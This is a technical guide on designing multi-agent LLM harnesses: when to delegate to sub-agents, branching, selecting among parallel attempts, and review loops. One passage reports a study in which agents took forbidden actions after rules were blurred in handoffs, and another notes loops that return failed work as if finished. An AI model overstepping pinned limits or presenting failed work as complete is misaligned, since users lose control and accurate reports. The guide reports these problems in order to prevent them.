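Yan and Anthropic were largely describing different kinds of work. Agents that only search can repeat each other's work but can't damage it, while agents that write code can produce parts that don't fit together. In its post, Anthropic called most coding a poor fit for several agents. Yan approved of Claude Code's sub-agents, which at that time usually answered questions rather than writing code.

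By 2026 the two companies' advice was much closer. In January, Anthropic recommended starting with one agent. It had seen teams spend months building elaborate multi-agent systems, then find that better prompts for a single agent worked equally well. In its tests, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. In April, Yan endorsed helpers that search, review or advise, as long as only one agent writes. Yan still considers free-form networks of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction".

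Cognition now lets a managing agent divide a large software project among several other agents, so its one-writer rule has exceptions. Getting this to work took more effort than the company expected. The managing agents acted as if the other agents had the same information they did, and the other agents didn't pass on discoveries that affected the rest of the team.

Advice on parallel edits still differs. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (April 2026) suggests having sub-agents update several files at once and warns only against two of them editing the same file. But work in separate files isn't necessarily independent, since the bird and the background in Yan's example could easily be in different files.

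Parallel work doesn't always save time either. Anthropic's 2025 post reports that running sub-agents and their tool calls in parallel cut research time by up to 90%, but only compared with an earlier version of the same system that did everything in sequence. Anthropic's January 2026 guidance warns that several agents often take longer overall than one, because they do so much more computation. The main benefit of using several agents is that they can cover more sources.

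### Dividing the work by context

Developers often divide work by type, with one agent to plan, one to write code and one to test it. In its January guidance, Anthropic advises against this because all three need to know why the code looks the way it does. In one of its experiments with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the sub-agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

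It recommends grouping tasks that need the same context. For the online shop, that could mean:

| Work | What the parts have to share | Division |
|---|---|---|
| Research return rules in Germany and in Japan | The question | Two sub-agents |
| Build a returns page and the service that supplies its data | The data format | Two agents, once the shop has fixed the format |
| Plan, write and test a new refund feature | Almost every decision | One agent |
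| Update the refund and invoice code for the new customer ID | How to treat orders without an ID | One agent |

A separate agent that only runs the tests is an exception, since it needs little of the history.

Anthropic's April guide nevertheless recommends a chain of sub-agents that design, implement and test a feature, provided the handoffs are clear. This can work if the design document contains everything the implementer needs. The missing field names in *AppSci-Bench* suggest that you can't rely on a model to write such a document, so the January advice is the safer default.

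*When to Use Subagents* (2026) addresses the same question by representing a task as a graph, where each step is a point and a line joins two steps if one depends on the other. Sub-agents tended to help when only a few lines connected one group of steps to the rest, and a single agent often did better when the steps were densely connected. Adding more agents, or letting sub-agents start their own, did not reliably help.

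### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested a single agent against four multi-agent arrangements: separate agents whose answers the system joins together, a lead agent with sub-agents, agents that debate as equals, and a lead agent whose sub-agents also exchange messages with each other. They gave every arrangement the same tools, prompts and total budget. They tested 260 configurations in all, using up to nine models on six benchmarks.

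The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with two of the arrangements:

| Benchmark | One agent | Lead agent with sub-agents | Separate agents, no lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Software bugs | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |
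| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |

The financial questions were well suited to being split among sub-agents because one could study news and regulation, another the company's official filings and a third its operations. The lead agent then combined their findings, and the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

The Minecraft tasks involved little work that could be divided. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. With sub-agents available, the lead agent assigned one to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Only the third was necessary, and the messages between them used up tokens that the agents needed for planning.

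Kim and colleagues find that extra agents bring little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This makes sense because a better agent leaves fewer failures to fix, while the coordination overhead stays the same. The rule matched 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in the software and command-line tests. But the 45% figure is uncertain because it comes from dividing two estimated coefficients, the first of which could be zero. A low success rate also isn't enough reason to add agents, since adding a lead agent made the command-line results worse.

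The study's most quoted figures are Kim and colleagues' estimates that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a lead agent checked the work. These are estimates, based on the tokens in the logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not of how many more tasks failed. Across all six benchmarks, separate agents succeeded 37.0% of the time, a lead agent with sub-agents 46.3% and a single agent 46.6%. Separate agents therefore failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent. A lead agent seems to prevent much of the harm that separate agents do, but on average a lead with sub-agents did no better than a single agent.

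The researchers also fitted a formula that predicts success from the model, the task and measures of coordination. It explained only about 37% of the variation in success across configurations it had not seen (R² = 0.373). A much simpler formula, based on just the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, did almost as well (R² = 0.360). The full formula picked the best arrangement for 87% of unseen configurations, but these came from the same benchmarks, so a developer with a different task still has to test one agent against several.

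The results of the software and command-line tests are also less certain. The researchers added these tests after a first version with 180 configurations, and used only 20 tasks per configuration, so the margin of error for each is about 20 points. The newest models tested were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Current models pass the 45% mark on more tasks, so extra agents should now help on fewer tasks.

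In a smaller test on web research, strong sub-agents with a weak lead did better than weak sub-agents with a strong lead, for all three model families. Developers who give sub-agents a cheaper model to save money should therefore check how this affects their results. Claude Code's file-search sub-agent used to run on the small model Haiku, but by default it now uses the main conversation's model, up to Opus.

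### Equal budgets

If several agents do better mainly because they use more tokens, the advantage should disappear when one agent gets the same number. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested this on questions that require several linked facts. They gave a single agent and five multi-agent designs the same limit on thinking tokens. These are averages over four models and two sets of questions:

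| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Best multi-agent design | Worst multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% | 38.7% |

With only 100 tokens, the models could hardly reason. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent did best, and with 10,000, the best designs did about as well as it did.

Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory, the data processing inequality:

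$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

$Y$ is the correct answer, $C$ is everything in the single agent's context, $M$ is the messages that other agents receive, and $I$ measures how much information one of these contains about another. Because the messages are made from the context, they can't contain more information about the answer than the context does, and they may contain less.

The inequality assumes that the model uses its context perfectly. When the researchers replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, a chain of agents that solved the question in steps did better than a single agent. With 30% replaced, the single agent was still ahead. It also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences, so some clutter in the context isn't enough reason to delegate.

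Tran and Kiela's result is good evidence against splitting up a chain of reasoning, but weaker evidence against delegating a search. The models in their test had no tools, so splitting the work brought in no new information. A sub-agent that reads 40 files can report facts that were never in the main agent's context. The main agent could read the files itself, but it would then have to work with all of them in its context.

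### Skills as sub-agents

Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared loading a skill's instructions into the main context with giving them to a sub-agent that carries them out and returns the result. They used 64 of the 87 tasks in SkillsBench, a set of long tasks that come with human-written skills.

With those skills, loading the instructions into the main context worked at least as well as using sub-agents for every model. Most of the skills described useful knowledge but didn't specify their inputs or outputs. The researchers then had models write new skills with step-by-step procedures and explicit inputs and outputs. One of these standardizes the results of a security scan. Its inputs are the location of the scan report, the required severity level and the columns to fill in, and its output is a list of records with eight named fields. With the new skills, sub-agents worked better than loading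 the instructions into the main context, especially for smaller models.

The models wrote these skills from successful runs of the same tasks, so the experiment left out 23 tasks that had no suitable skills. Both methods used skills written this way, so the comparison is fair, but a developer's skills will rarely match a new task so closely. The new skills differed from the old ones in their procedures as well as their inputs and outputs, so the experiment can't show which change mattered more.

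For strong models such as GPT-5.3 Codex, the sub-agents lowered the peak context, the most tokens any one context held, on over 80% of tasks. For example, if the main context holds 50,000 tokens and a subtask adds 30,000, a single agent's context reaches 80,000. With a sub-agent, the main context stays just above 50,000, and the sub-agent's context holds 30,000 plus the brief.

However, total token use was substantially higher. Piriyakulkij and colleagues attribute this to information that has to be in both contexts. Agents also called more skills per task when the skills ran as sub-agents, so additional work may account for some of the extra tokens.

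A skill that only helps the agent choose what to do is a poor candidate for a sub-agent. In a further test with a small model, the best arrangement was to load such guidance into the main context and use sub-agents for skills that produce a defined result. The shop could load its page on damaged deliveries into the main context, because it affects the rest of the conversation, and have a sub-agent search through old courier claims.

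### When to delegate and how it fails

A developer should have the agent delegate work if a brief can contain everything the work needs, the result will be much shorter than the work that produced it, and no other agent will change the same things or make decisions that affect the work. Searching for the code that uses the email column meets these conditions, but rewriting that code doesn't, because every edit depends on how the shop decides to treat guest orders.

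Anthropic suggests delegating when a task involves ten or more files or at least three independent pieces, or when a lookup returns over 1,000 tokens that are mostly irrelevant. These are rules of thumb without published measurements. It also helps if the main agent has other work to do meanwhile. Under the delegation rules reproduced in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), an agent should delegate side tasks but do urgent work itself if its next step depends on the result. For example, the column search can run while the shop decides what to do about guest orders.

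One sign of failure is a limit in the main context that is missing or weaker in the brief. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested whether rules stay binding after a handoff between agents. When the next agent got the rule's exact status directly, every rule stayed binding and no agent did anything forbidden. When the handoff blurred who was responsible for the rule, the rule stopped being binding in 76.7% of cases, and the agent took a forbidden action in 60.8%. The harness should therefore copy the user's pinned limits into each brief word for word, instead of relying on the main agent to restate them.

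Duplicated work shows up as the same searches or files in several logs. When Anthropic's lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one sub-agent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Each brief should state what the other sub-agents are covering. The main agent can also duplicate work by repeating a search it has delegated. In *Lost in Delegation*, lead agents put less trust in a sub-agent's research even when their instructions described it as a specialist in factual questions. If a sub-agent's report cites a file and line number for each finding, the main agent can check a few of them without redoing the search.

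Contradictory edits are harder to notice, because each part can pass its own tests. Suppose two sub-agents update the shop's code for the new customer ID. One edits the refund code and leaves the ID empty for guest orders, while the other edits the invoice code and sets it to zero. Each part works alone, but when an invoice for a guest order reaches the refund code, the refund code looks for customer number zero. A test that runs both parts together would reveal the conflict. The shop can prevent it by choosing one rule for guest orders before the edits begin and giving only one agent write access.

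## Running separate branches from the same starting point

A branch starts from a copy of the main agent's whole context, so the main agent doesn't have to restate anything, whereas a sub-agent starts with only the information in its brief. *Organizing Context in a Multi-Agent Harness* (Bengre and Curme, 2026) describes a toolkit that offers both. Suppose an agent traces an error to one function and then delegates the fix. A sub-agent would have to read the same files and find the same evidence again, but a branch already has both in its context.

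The copy also includes history that the branch doesn't need. Five branches from a context of 60,000 tokens hold 300,000 tokens of history between them. Prompt caching lowers the cost, but the irrelevant history remains in each branch's context. Bengre and Curme therefore recommend a fresh context for self-contained research questions. They also recommend one for reviewers, who might otherwise adopt the main agent's view of its own work.

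Branches have three main uses:

| Use | What the branches do | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Side work | Answer a question or complete a subtask | The harness discards the branch or keeps a short result |
| Several attempts | Each try to complete the same task | The harness keeps one attempt |
| Tree search | Try different next steps from a partial attempt | The harness continues from the most promising step |

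### How a harness runs a branch

Suppose the online shop's agent has read all the code that uses the email column, and the developer wants three attempts at rewriting it:

1. The harness saves the context and the state of the files.
2. It makes three copies of both and gives each a label. In Erik's framework, every recorded step carries a branch ID.
3. It adds an instruction to the end of each copy. The instructions can differ, or the harness can rely on chance to produce different attempts.
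4. Each branch runs its own loop and adds only to its own history. Erik's harness goes through the unfinished branches in turn and advances each by one step.
5. The harness tests the three results, keeps one and discards the others.

Because only one attempt survives, the three cannot leave the shop with contradictory edits, as two sub-agents working on different parts could.

Without separate copies of the conversation, the branches' histories get mixed together. Anthropic warns that if a user opens the same Claude Code session in two terminals without branching, messages from both terminals end up in one transcript.

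### Side questions

Erik gives the example of a data analysis that takes 10 to 20 minutes. Once it finishes, the user can explore several follow-up questions in branches without repeating the analysis or changing the main conversation.

OpenClaw has a command for side questions that come up during a run. It copies the current context, answers the question separately, and writes neither the question nor the answer to the session's history. This suits a question like "Which files have you changed so far?" But if the answer leads the user to a decision, the user has to tell the main agent, which has no record of the exchange. Anthropic's Claude Code has separate commands for switching to a copy of the conversation, running a copy in the background, and handing over a side task whose result comes back to the main conversation.

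### Folding side work into a summary

An agent can also open and close branches itself. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave an agent one tool to open a branch and describe a subtask, and another to close the branch and report the outcome. The harness then removes the steps in between and keeps only the report. The context before the branch stays cached.

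They compared folding with keeping the full history and with summarizing it whenever it filled the context. All three methods ran on Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-sized open model, and could use up to about 327,000 tokens in total, but folding and summarizing had to work within 32,000 at a time.

| Method | Web research, untrained | Web research, trained | Software bugs, untrained | Software bugs, trained |
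|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 47.8% | 54.0% | 55.2% | 57.4% |
| Summarize | 38.6% | 52.7% | 48.8% | 55.0% |
| Fold branches | 42.0% | 62.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |

Without training, folding did slightly better than summarizing but worse than keeping everything. With training, it came out ahead on web research, but on software bugs it led by only three out of 500.

Much of the gain came from rewards designed for folding, which penalized the agent for doing lengthy work in the main context or straying from a branch's subtask. With the same training as the other methods, folding scored 56.7% and 56.4%. The methods also had the same budget limits, but their actual use differed. The fully trained folding agent made 19 tool calls per research question, compared with 10 for the trained agent that kept everything.

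Folding kept the main context to about 8,000 tokens in runs that processed over 100,000. Letting several branches run at once didn't help. That version scored 61.3%, even though it read 110 web pages per question instead of 80.

*MM-ContextFold* (2026) extends the method to images, which stay in the branches while only text returns to the main context. Other papers use "folding" for methods closer to compaction. In *MEMENTO* (2026), the agent carries notes into a new context when the old one is full. This raised accuracy by 8.3 points over a single context, but was only slightly better than ordinary compaction. *Folio* (2026), which lets the agent recover folded history, solved 66 of 75 tasks, compared with 54 for the same system with its usual context management. Its lead over Claude Code, which solved 59, could be due to chance.

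*Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that Context-Folding depends on the model to open a branch before the context fills up, so a developer should keep automatic compaction as a backup.

### Copying files and outside systems

Copying a conversation doesn't copy the files it describes. If two branches work in the same folder, one can overwrite the other's edits, leaving both with histories that no longer match the files.

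In *Fork, Explore, Commit*, Wang and Zheng (2026) built a file system for branching agents. Each branch can access the whole folder, but the system copies a file only when a branch first changes it. Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000. The original files stay read-only while the branches run. When one branch succeeds, the system applies its changes and invalidates the other branches, because the files they started from have changed. The system cannot merge the work of two branches.

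Ordinary undo features often miss changes. Anthropic says that rewinding a Claude Code session restores edits made with its file tools, but not changes made by shell commands or most sub-agents. A package the agent installed may therefore still be there after the conversation is rewound to a point before the installation. Some branches also need a copy of running programs. *DeltaBox* (2026) makes this copy while the agent waits for the model's response, so the agent loses little time.

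Discarding a branch doesn't undo the emails or payments it has already sent. If three branches each pay a customer's refund, the customer gets three refunds, even if the harness later discards two of the branches. Wang and Zheng suggest holding all outside actions until the harness has chosen a branch, although they haven't built this. Holding an action works only if the branch can continue without a reply. If the next step depends on whether the payment went through, the harness has to choose a branch before paying. For tests, the shop can give each branch its own copy of the database and a fake payment service.

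An agent restored to a state from before it issued a refund no longer has that refund in its context and may issue it again. *Agent libOS* (2026) therefore keeps the record of outside actions when it restores an earlier state. When it creates a branch, it drops any pending model actions so that two copies cannot both carry them out.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose each attempt at a task has a 40% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that five attempts include at least one success is

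$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^5 \approx 92\%$$

But if the harness picks one of the five at random, its chance of picking a success is still 40%, so the gain comes entirely from the test or judge that chooses among them.

Let $p$ be the success rate of one attempt, $s$ the share of correct attempts that pass the test, and $f$ the share of wrong attempts that pass. If the harness picks at random among the attempts that passed, its pick is correct with probability

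$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

The table uses this formula for $p = 40\%$ and assumes a random pick when nothing passes:

| Correct attempts that pass | Wrong attempts that pass | Success with 5 attempts | Success with 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 5% | 85% | 92% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% |

With an imperfect test, extra attempts soon stop helping, because at least one almost always passes already and the remaining errors come from the test accepting wrong attempts. The problem is worse on hard tasks. If only 2% of attempts are correct, then even with the test in the second row, only 27% of the attempts that pass are correct. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern in mathematics problems, where the more attempts a model needed before one passed, the more likely that one was to be wrong.

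Attempts are also rarely independent. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half, its average is still 40%, but five attempts include a success only about 50% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially accurate models and those from the same developer, so using different models helps less than one might hope. Branches that share a long history also share any false belief in it, so it is sensible to start some attempts from scratch.

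### Parallel attempts in practice

Published gains from parallel attempts often assume that a correct attempt is always selected when one exists. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) pooled runs from the whole leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, and reports that at least one run succeeded on 98.9% of the tasks. A selector would reach that rate only if it always recognized a correct run. *MolmoWeb* (2026) reports a gain of over 20 points from four attempts at web tasks, but the judge that picked the best attempt also decided whether it had succeeded, so a failed attempt that the judge mistook for correct would count as a success.

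Automatic tests give developers a better basis for choosing. With a reliable pass-or-fail test, the harness can also run attempts one at a time and stop at the first pass. In the 40% example with a perfect test, this gives the same 92% success with an average of 2.3 attempts instead of five, but takes longer than running all five at once.

Another way to save money is to reuse the beginning of an earlier attempt. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *SWE-Replay*, compared ten coding attempts from scratch with a method that often branches from the middle of an old one:

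1. The agent makes its first attempt from scratch.
2. For each of the other nine, the harness decides at random whether to start again or branch.
3. To branch, it rules out attempts whose code broke existing tests. It then favors steps that the agent reached after reading an unusual set of files, or where the agent reasoned at length.
4. It restores the files by applying the saved changes. If the agent also changed something else, such as installed packages, it repeats the original commands.
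5. The agent replaces the chosen step with a new one and continues.

With Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, this reduced the cost per bug from $2.88 to $2.38, while the success rate barely changed, from 75.4% to 75.6%. In a test on 50 bugs with a smaller model, letting a model choose where to branch solved one bug fewer than choosing at random and more than doubled the cost per bug, from $1.53 to $3.31.

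Some tasks have a score rather than a pass mark, such as making a program run faster. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested 12 such tasks with the open model Qwen3.8-27B. Twenty separate agents already achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that about 100 brought. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of $N$ attempts is

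$$\mu + \sigma a_N$$

where $a_N$ is about 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for 100. On one machine learning task, a single agent averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8. The formula predicts a best score of about 70 from ten agents and 82 from 100. The first nine extra agents therefore add 18 points, and the next 90 add only 11.

Teams of agents that shared notes usually did better on these tasks than agents working separately. On the same task, teams of ten averaged 79.0, while the best of ten separate agents scored 69.1 for the same number of agent-hours. When 100 agents were split into ten teams, the best team beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. It also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one.

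At equal dollar cost, these teams beat five runs of the stronger model GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks. That model's scores were high but varied little, so extra runs gave the harness few better results to choose from. The results apply to tasks that can be scored automatically and reliably, unlike customer conversations.

### Searching a tree of partial attempts

A tree search branches at individual steps instead of repeating whole runs. The agent proposes several next actions, a model scores them, and the harness continues with the highest-scoring one. If that path turns out badly, the harness returns to an earlier point and tries another action. Tree of Thoughts (2023) applied this to written reasoning, and LATS (2024) applied it to agents' actions.

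Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025), in *WebOperator*, tested a newer version with GPT-4o on the 155 tasks that they used from WebArena-Lite:

| Version | Success rate | Actions proposed per task |
|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 47.7% | 9.3 |
| One at a time, with invalid actions rejected | 53.5% | 8.7 |
| Several candidates, without going back | 54.8% | 25.3 |
| Simple tree search | 51.6% | 24.8 |
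| Full tree search | 60.0% | 31.3 |

Rejecting invalid actions let the agent complete nine more tasks with slightly fewer proposals. The full search completed another ten tasks but needed 3.6 times as many proposals. Simple tree search did worse than never backtracking, partly because it is hard to return websites to an earlier state.

The full version therefore returns to an earlier page in a separate browser tab and compares each page with what the agent saw before. If they differ, it gives up on that path. It also postpones actions that look irreversible. When an action changes something on the server, the harness abandons all earlier branch points and starts a new tree from there. A refund agent built this way could compare several interpretations of a request, but only before paying the refund.

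Voting on which action to take is a poor substitute for scoring the actions reliably. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), an agent that took the most common of 20 proposed actions at each step succeeded on 15.1% of tasks in one benchmark, compared with 22.6% when it proposed only one. This is probably because differently worded versions of the same action split the vote.

### Whether branching makes results steadier

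Branching can make an agent succeed more consistently, even though the path of a run becomes less predictable because the agent tries more routes. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on a task has a 17% chance of succeeding on all eight of eight runs (pass^8). If it makes three independent attempts on each run and a perfect test selects among them, its success rate rises to 99.2% and pass^8 to 94%. With a test that passes 90% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones, pass^8 is about 60%, and with random selection it stays at 17%.

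These figures also depend on the test's error rates staying the same. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that wrong answers from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, so developers should measure those rates again when they change the model.

Two runs can both pass a perfect test and still produce different results, such as different ways of storing guest orders. If later work depends on one of these results, the test should check for it.

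## Having the work checked and revised

A test that chooses among branches can only keep or discard each attempt. In a review loop, a reviewer reports what is wrong with one attempt, and the agent corrects it. Models are much better at correcting faults that someone points out than at finding them, so the hard part is designing the check.

### Who checks, and what they report

Erik's framework can have the agent review a single tool call or the finished work. The agent redoes only the call if its result is poor, and continues from where it stopped if the finished work is poor. Reviewing single calls keeps a bad result from affecting later steps, but the review happens after the call has run, so an irreversible action still needs a hook that checks it beforehand. Reviewing the finished work can reveal faults that no single step contains, such as two files that treat guest orders differently.

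The developer also has to choose a reviewer:

| Reviewer | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or other code | Applies the same standard every time and uses few tokens | Covers only what someone thought to test |
| The same agent, in the same context | Has the request and all the earlier decisions | Rereads its own reasons and tends to accept them |
| A fresh copy of the model | Reads the work without the history behind it | May object to something the user asked for |
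| A different model | Is less likely to make the same mistakes | Adds a second model to pay for and test |

A reviewer can return a verdict or a list of faults. A verdict is enough if the harness will start again from scratch. To correct existing work, the agent needs to know where the fault is and how to reproduce it. If the reviewer reports only that "the refund test failed", the agent still has to search for the cause, but the fix is nearly obvious if the reviewer reports that "the refund for a guest order looks for customer number zero".

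### One review loop, step by step

Anthropic's January 2026 guidance on multi-agent systems includes the code for a loop with a checking sub-agent. For the online shop's refund code, it would work like this:

1. The coding agent receives the requirements, which include leaving the customer ID empty for guest orders, and writes the code.
2. The harness starts the checker in a fresh context with the requirements, a list of the changed files and tools for running tests.
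3. The checker runs all the tests and reports that refunds for guest orders crash.
4. The harness adds this fault to the requirements and calls the coding agent again.
5. The agent corrects the code, and the checker repeats every test, including those that passed before.
6. If everything passes, the harness returns the work. After three failed attempts, it stops with an error.

The error matters because, without it, the loop would return its last failed attempt as if it were finished. A person should get the latest version and be told which faults remain. The developer can also have the loop stop early when the agent repeats an earlier version exactly, or when the reviewer reports no fault serious enough to justify another round.

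### Why the check must carry information

Suppose 70% of first attempts are right. The agent redoes every rejected attempt once, again with a 70% chance of success, and nobody reviews the redone work. The table follows 100 attempts with two possible reviewers:

| | Rejects 60% of wrong work and 10% of right work | Rejects 30% of everything |
|---|---|---|
| Right attempts that it accepts | 63 | 49 |
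| Attempts that the agent redoes | 25 | 30 |
| Redone attempts that are right | 17.5 | 21 |
| Right in the end | 80.5 | 70 |

The reviewer that rejects 30% of everything causes more rework but gains nothing, because its rejections have no connection with whether the work is right. In general, if $p$ is the agent's success rate, $w$ the share of wrong work that the reviewer rejects and $r$ the share of right work that it rejects, the final success rate is

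$$p + p(1-p)(w - r)$$

The review helps only if $w$ is larger than $r$. A reviewer that rejects 20% of wrong work and 40% of right work would lower success from 70% to 65.8%. The gain shrinks as the agent improves. If 95% of first attempts are right, the better reviewer in the table raises success by only 2.4 percentage points, and about three quarters of the attempts it rejects were right.

As with parallel attempts, more rounds raise the success rate only up to a limit. If the agent redoes its work until the better reviewer accepts it, the success rate approaches 84%. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference between this limit and the original success rate the "verifier gain", which here is 14 points. Developers can estimate this gain without running a loop by having the reviewer judge a sample of attempts that they have already marked as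 right or wrong.

The calculation treats each redo as a fresh attempt. A reviewer who points out a specific, real fault can make the redo more likely to succeed, but reporting a fault that doesn't exist can make it less likely, because the agent may break working code to satisfy the reviewer.

### Finding faults and fixing them

Two methods from 2023 drew attention to self-review. In Self-Refine, a model writes an answer, criticizes it and revises it. In Reflexion, an agent writes notes on a failed attempt and uses them in the next one. Both papers reported gains. Later that year, Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made it worse.

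The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* explains much of this disagreement. It found that self-correction worked well with reliable outside feedback, such as test results. It found no study showing that self-correction worked in general tasks when the feedback came only from a prompted model.

Reasoning models, which think at length before they answer, have not changed this much. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, gave 34 models 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law essays and mathematics. Each problem had a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passed only if it met them all. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result without guidance, but it did far better with feedback:

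| What Gemini 2.5 Pro received before each revision | First answer | Fifth answer |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 29.5% | 31.3% |
| The complete checklist | 29.5% | 75.8% |
| The requirements that its last answer had failed | 29.5% | 94.7% |

Claude Opus 4.1 improved only from 18.7% to 20.8% on its own, but reached 98.4% when told which requirements it had failed. A real reviewer will rarely help this much. Many of the checklists came from reference answers, so naming a failed requirement could reveal part of the solution.

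One reason for the small gains is that reasoning models already check their own work, so a further round of self-review catches little more. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, but in only 1 to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also found that adding correction steps took a lot of time and brought limited improvement in reasoning models. These findings fit Anthropic's advice for Claude Opus 5, which is to delete prompt instructions that tell the model to verify its work.

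Acting on correct feedback is a separate skill, and the newest models are very good at it. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on writing texts with an exact number of words, required words in certain places or limits on each sentence. After each draft, a program reported every remaining fault. Within eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol met the requirements in 99.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, and the weakest model, Qwen3 1.7B, in 17.4%.

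Model size did not reliably predict this skill. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 75.8% of cases, while Qwen3 32B, with four times as many parameters, succeeded in 56.0%. A developer who wants a cheaper model to make the corrections should therefore test it on known faults, separately from the reviewer.

### Bias toward a model's own work

An agent that reviews its own work may repeat the mistake that caused the fault. Lu and colleagues compared 37 open models as reviewers on nine sets of problems. Models gained least from reviewing their own answers and most from reviews by a different family of models. Reviewers were more likely to accept a wrong solution the more it resembled what they would have written themselves. Training models to reason made them worse at checking their own answers but better at checking answers from other families.

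Reviews also helped more on mathematics and logic problems than on factual questions, where checking an answer requires much the same knowledge as giving it. The largest of these models had 72 billion parameters, and all are now old, so developers should measure the gain again with current models.

Where the work appears in the context can matter as much as which model wrote it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that models distinguish working code from failing code better in a fresh context than when they rate code they wrote earlier in the conversation, and that more reasoning does not reliably help. A fresh context is therefore worth trying before switching to a different model.

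Some apparent favoritism has other causes. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Style, Not Self* (2026) had models choose between two solutions without knowing which model wrote each one. Claude Haiku chose its own code over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also chose Claude's code over DeepSeek's about 64% of the time. When only one solution had documentation, Claude chose that one 84% of the time. When all the code had the same style, no significant preference remained.

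A model's bias toward its own work is clearest when it judges the quality of free text. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports little or no such bias when models revise text against instructions that code can check. A model should therefore be less biased when checking refund code against a list of requirements than when judging whether an email to a customer sounds friendly.

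### What the reviewer should know

Cognition has a separate agent review the code that Devin writes. In April 2026, Yan reported that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per code change and about 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors, missing edge cases and security holes. The reviewer worked best when it shared no context with the coding agent beforehand.

According to Yan, a reviewer that starts from the code has to work out what it does, and can question choices that the author took for granted. It can even question the user's instructions, for example if the user asked for something insecure. It also has a short context, while the author may have been working for hours.

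These figures are the company's own count, and there was no control group. Yan doesn't report how many findings were false alarms, or how many of the bugs Devin or a person would have found anyway. He also gives no figures for the claim that a clean context works best.

A reviewer who has only the code can find a crash but can't tell when a working feature isn't what the user wanted, which is a good argument for telling the reviewer more. Anthropic warns that a separate code reviewer doesn't know how the author explored the problem and arrived at the solution. Yan's own earlier advice was to share as much context as possible between agents.

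*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested how much a reviewer should see. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 programs, documents and scripts, each with five planted errors. Its F1 score combines the share of errors it found with the share of its findings that were real.

| What the reviewer had in its context | F1 |
|---|---|
| Only the work | 28.6% |
| The whole conversation | 27.1% |
| The work and the original prompt | 23.8% |
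| The whole conversation and a first review | 21.7% |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows is clearly more than chance. A fresh reviewer did better than a second review in the old conversation, but it wasn't clearly better than a single self-review. Adding the original prompt didn't help, but that is weak evidence against telling the reviewer what the user wants, because a reviewer can notice a planted contradiction or a wrong fact without knowing the request. All the reviewers missed more than 70% of the errors, so none could replace tests.

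In Cognition's system, the reviewer sends its findings to the coding agent, which compares them with the user's instructions and its own earlier decisions and chooses which to act on. Yan considers this step key to preventing endless loops, work outside the task and changes that the user doesn't want. With some prompting for this step, current models make reasonable choices.

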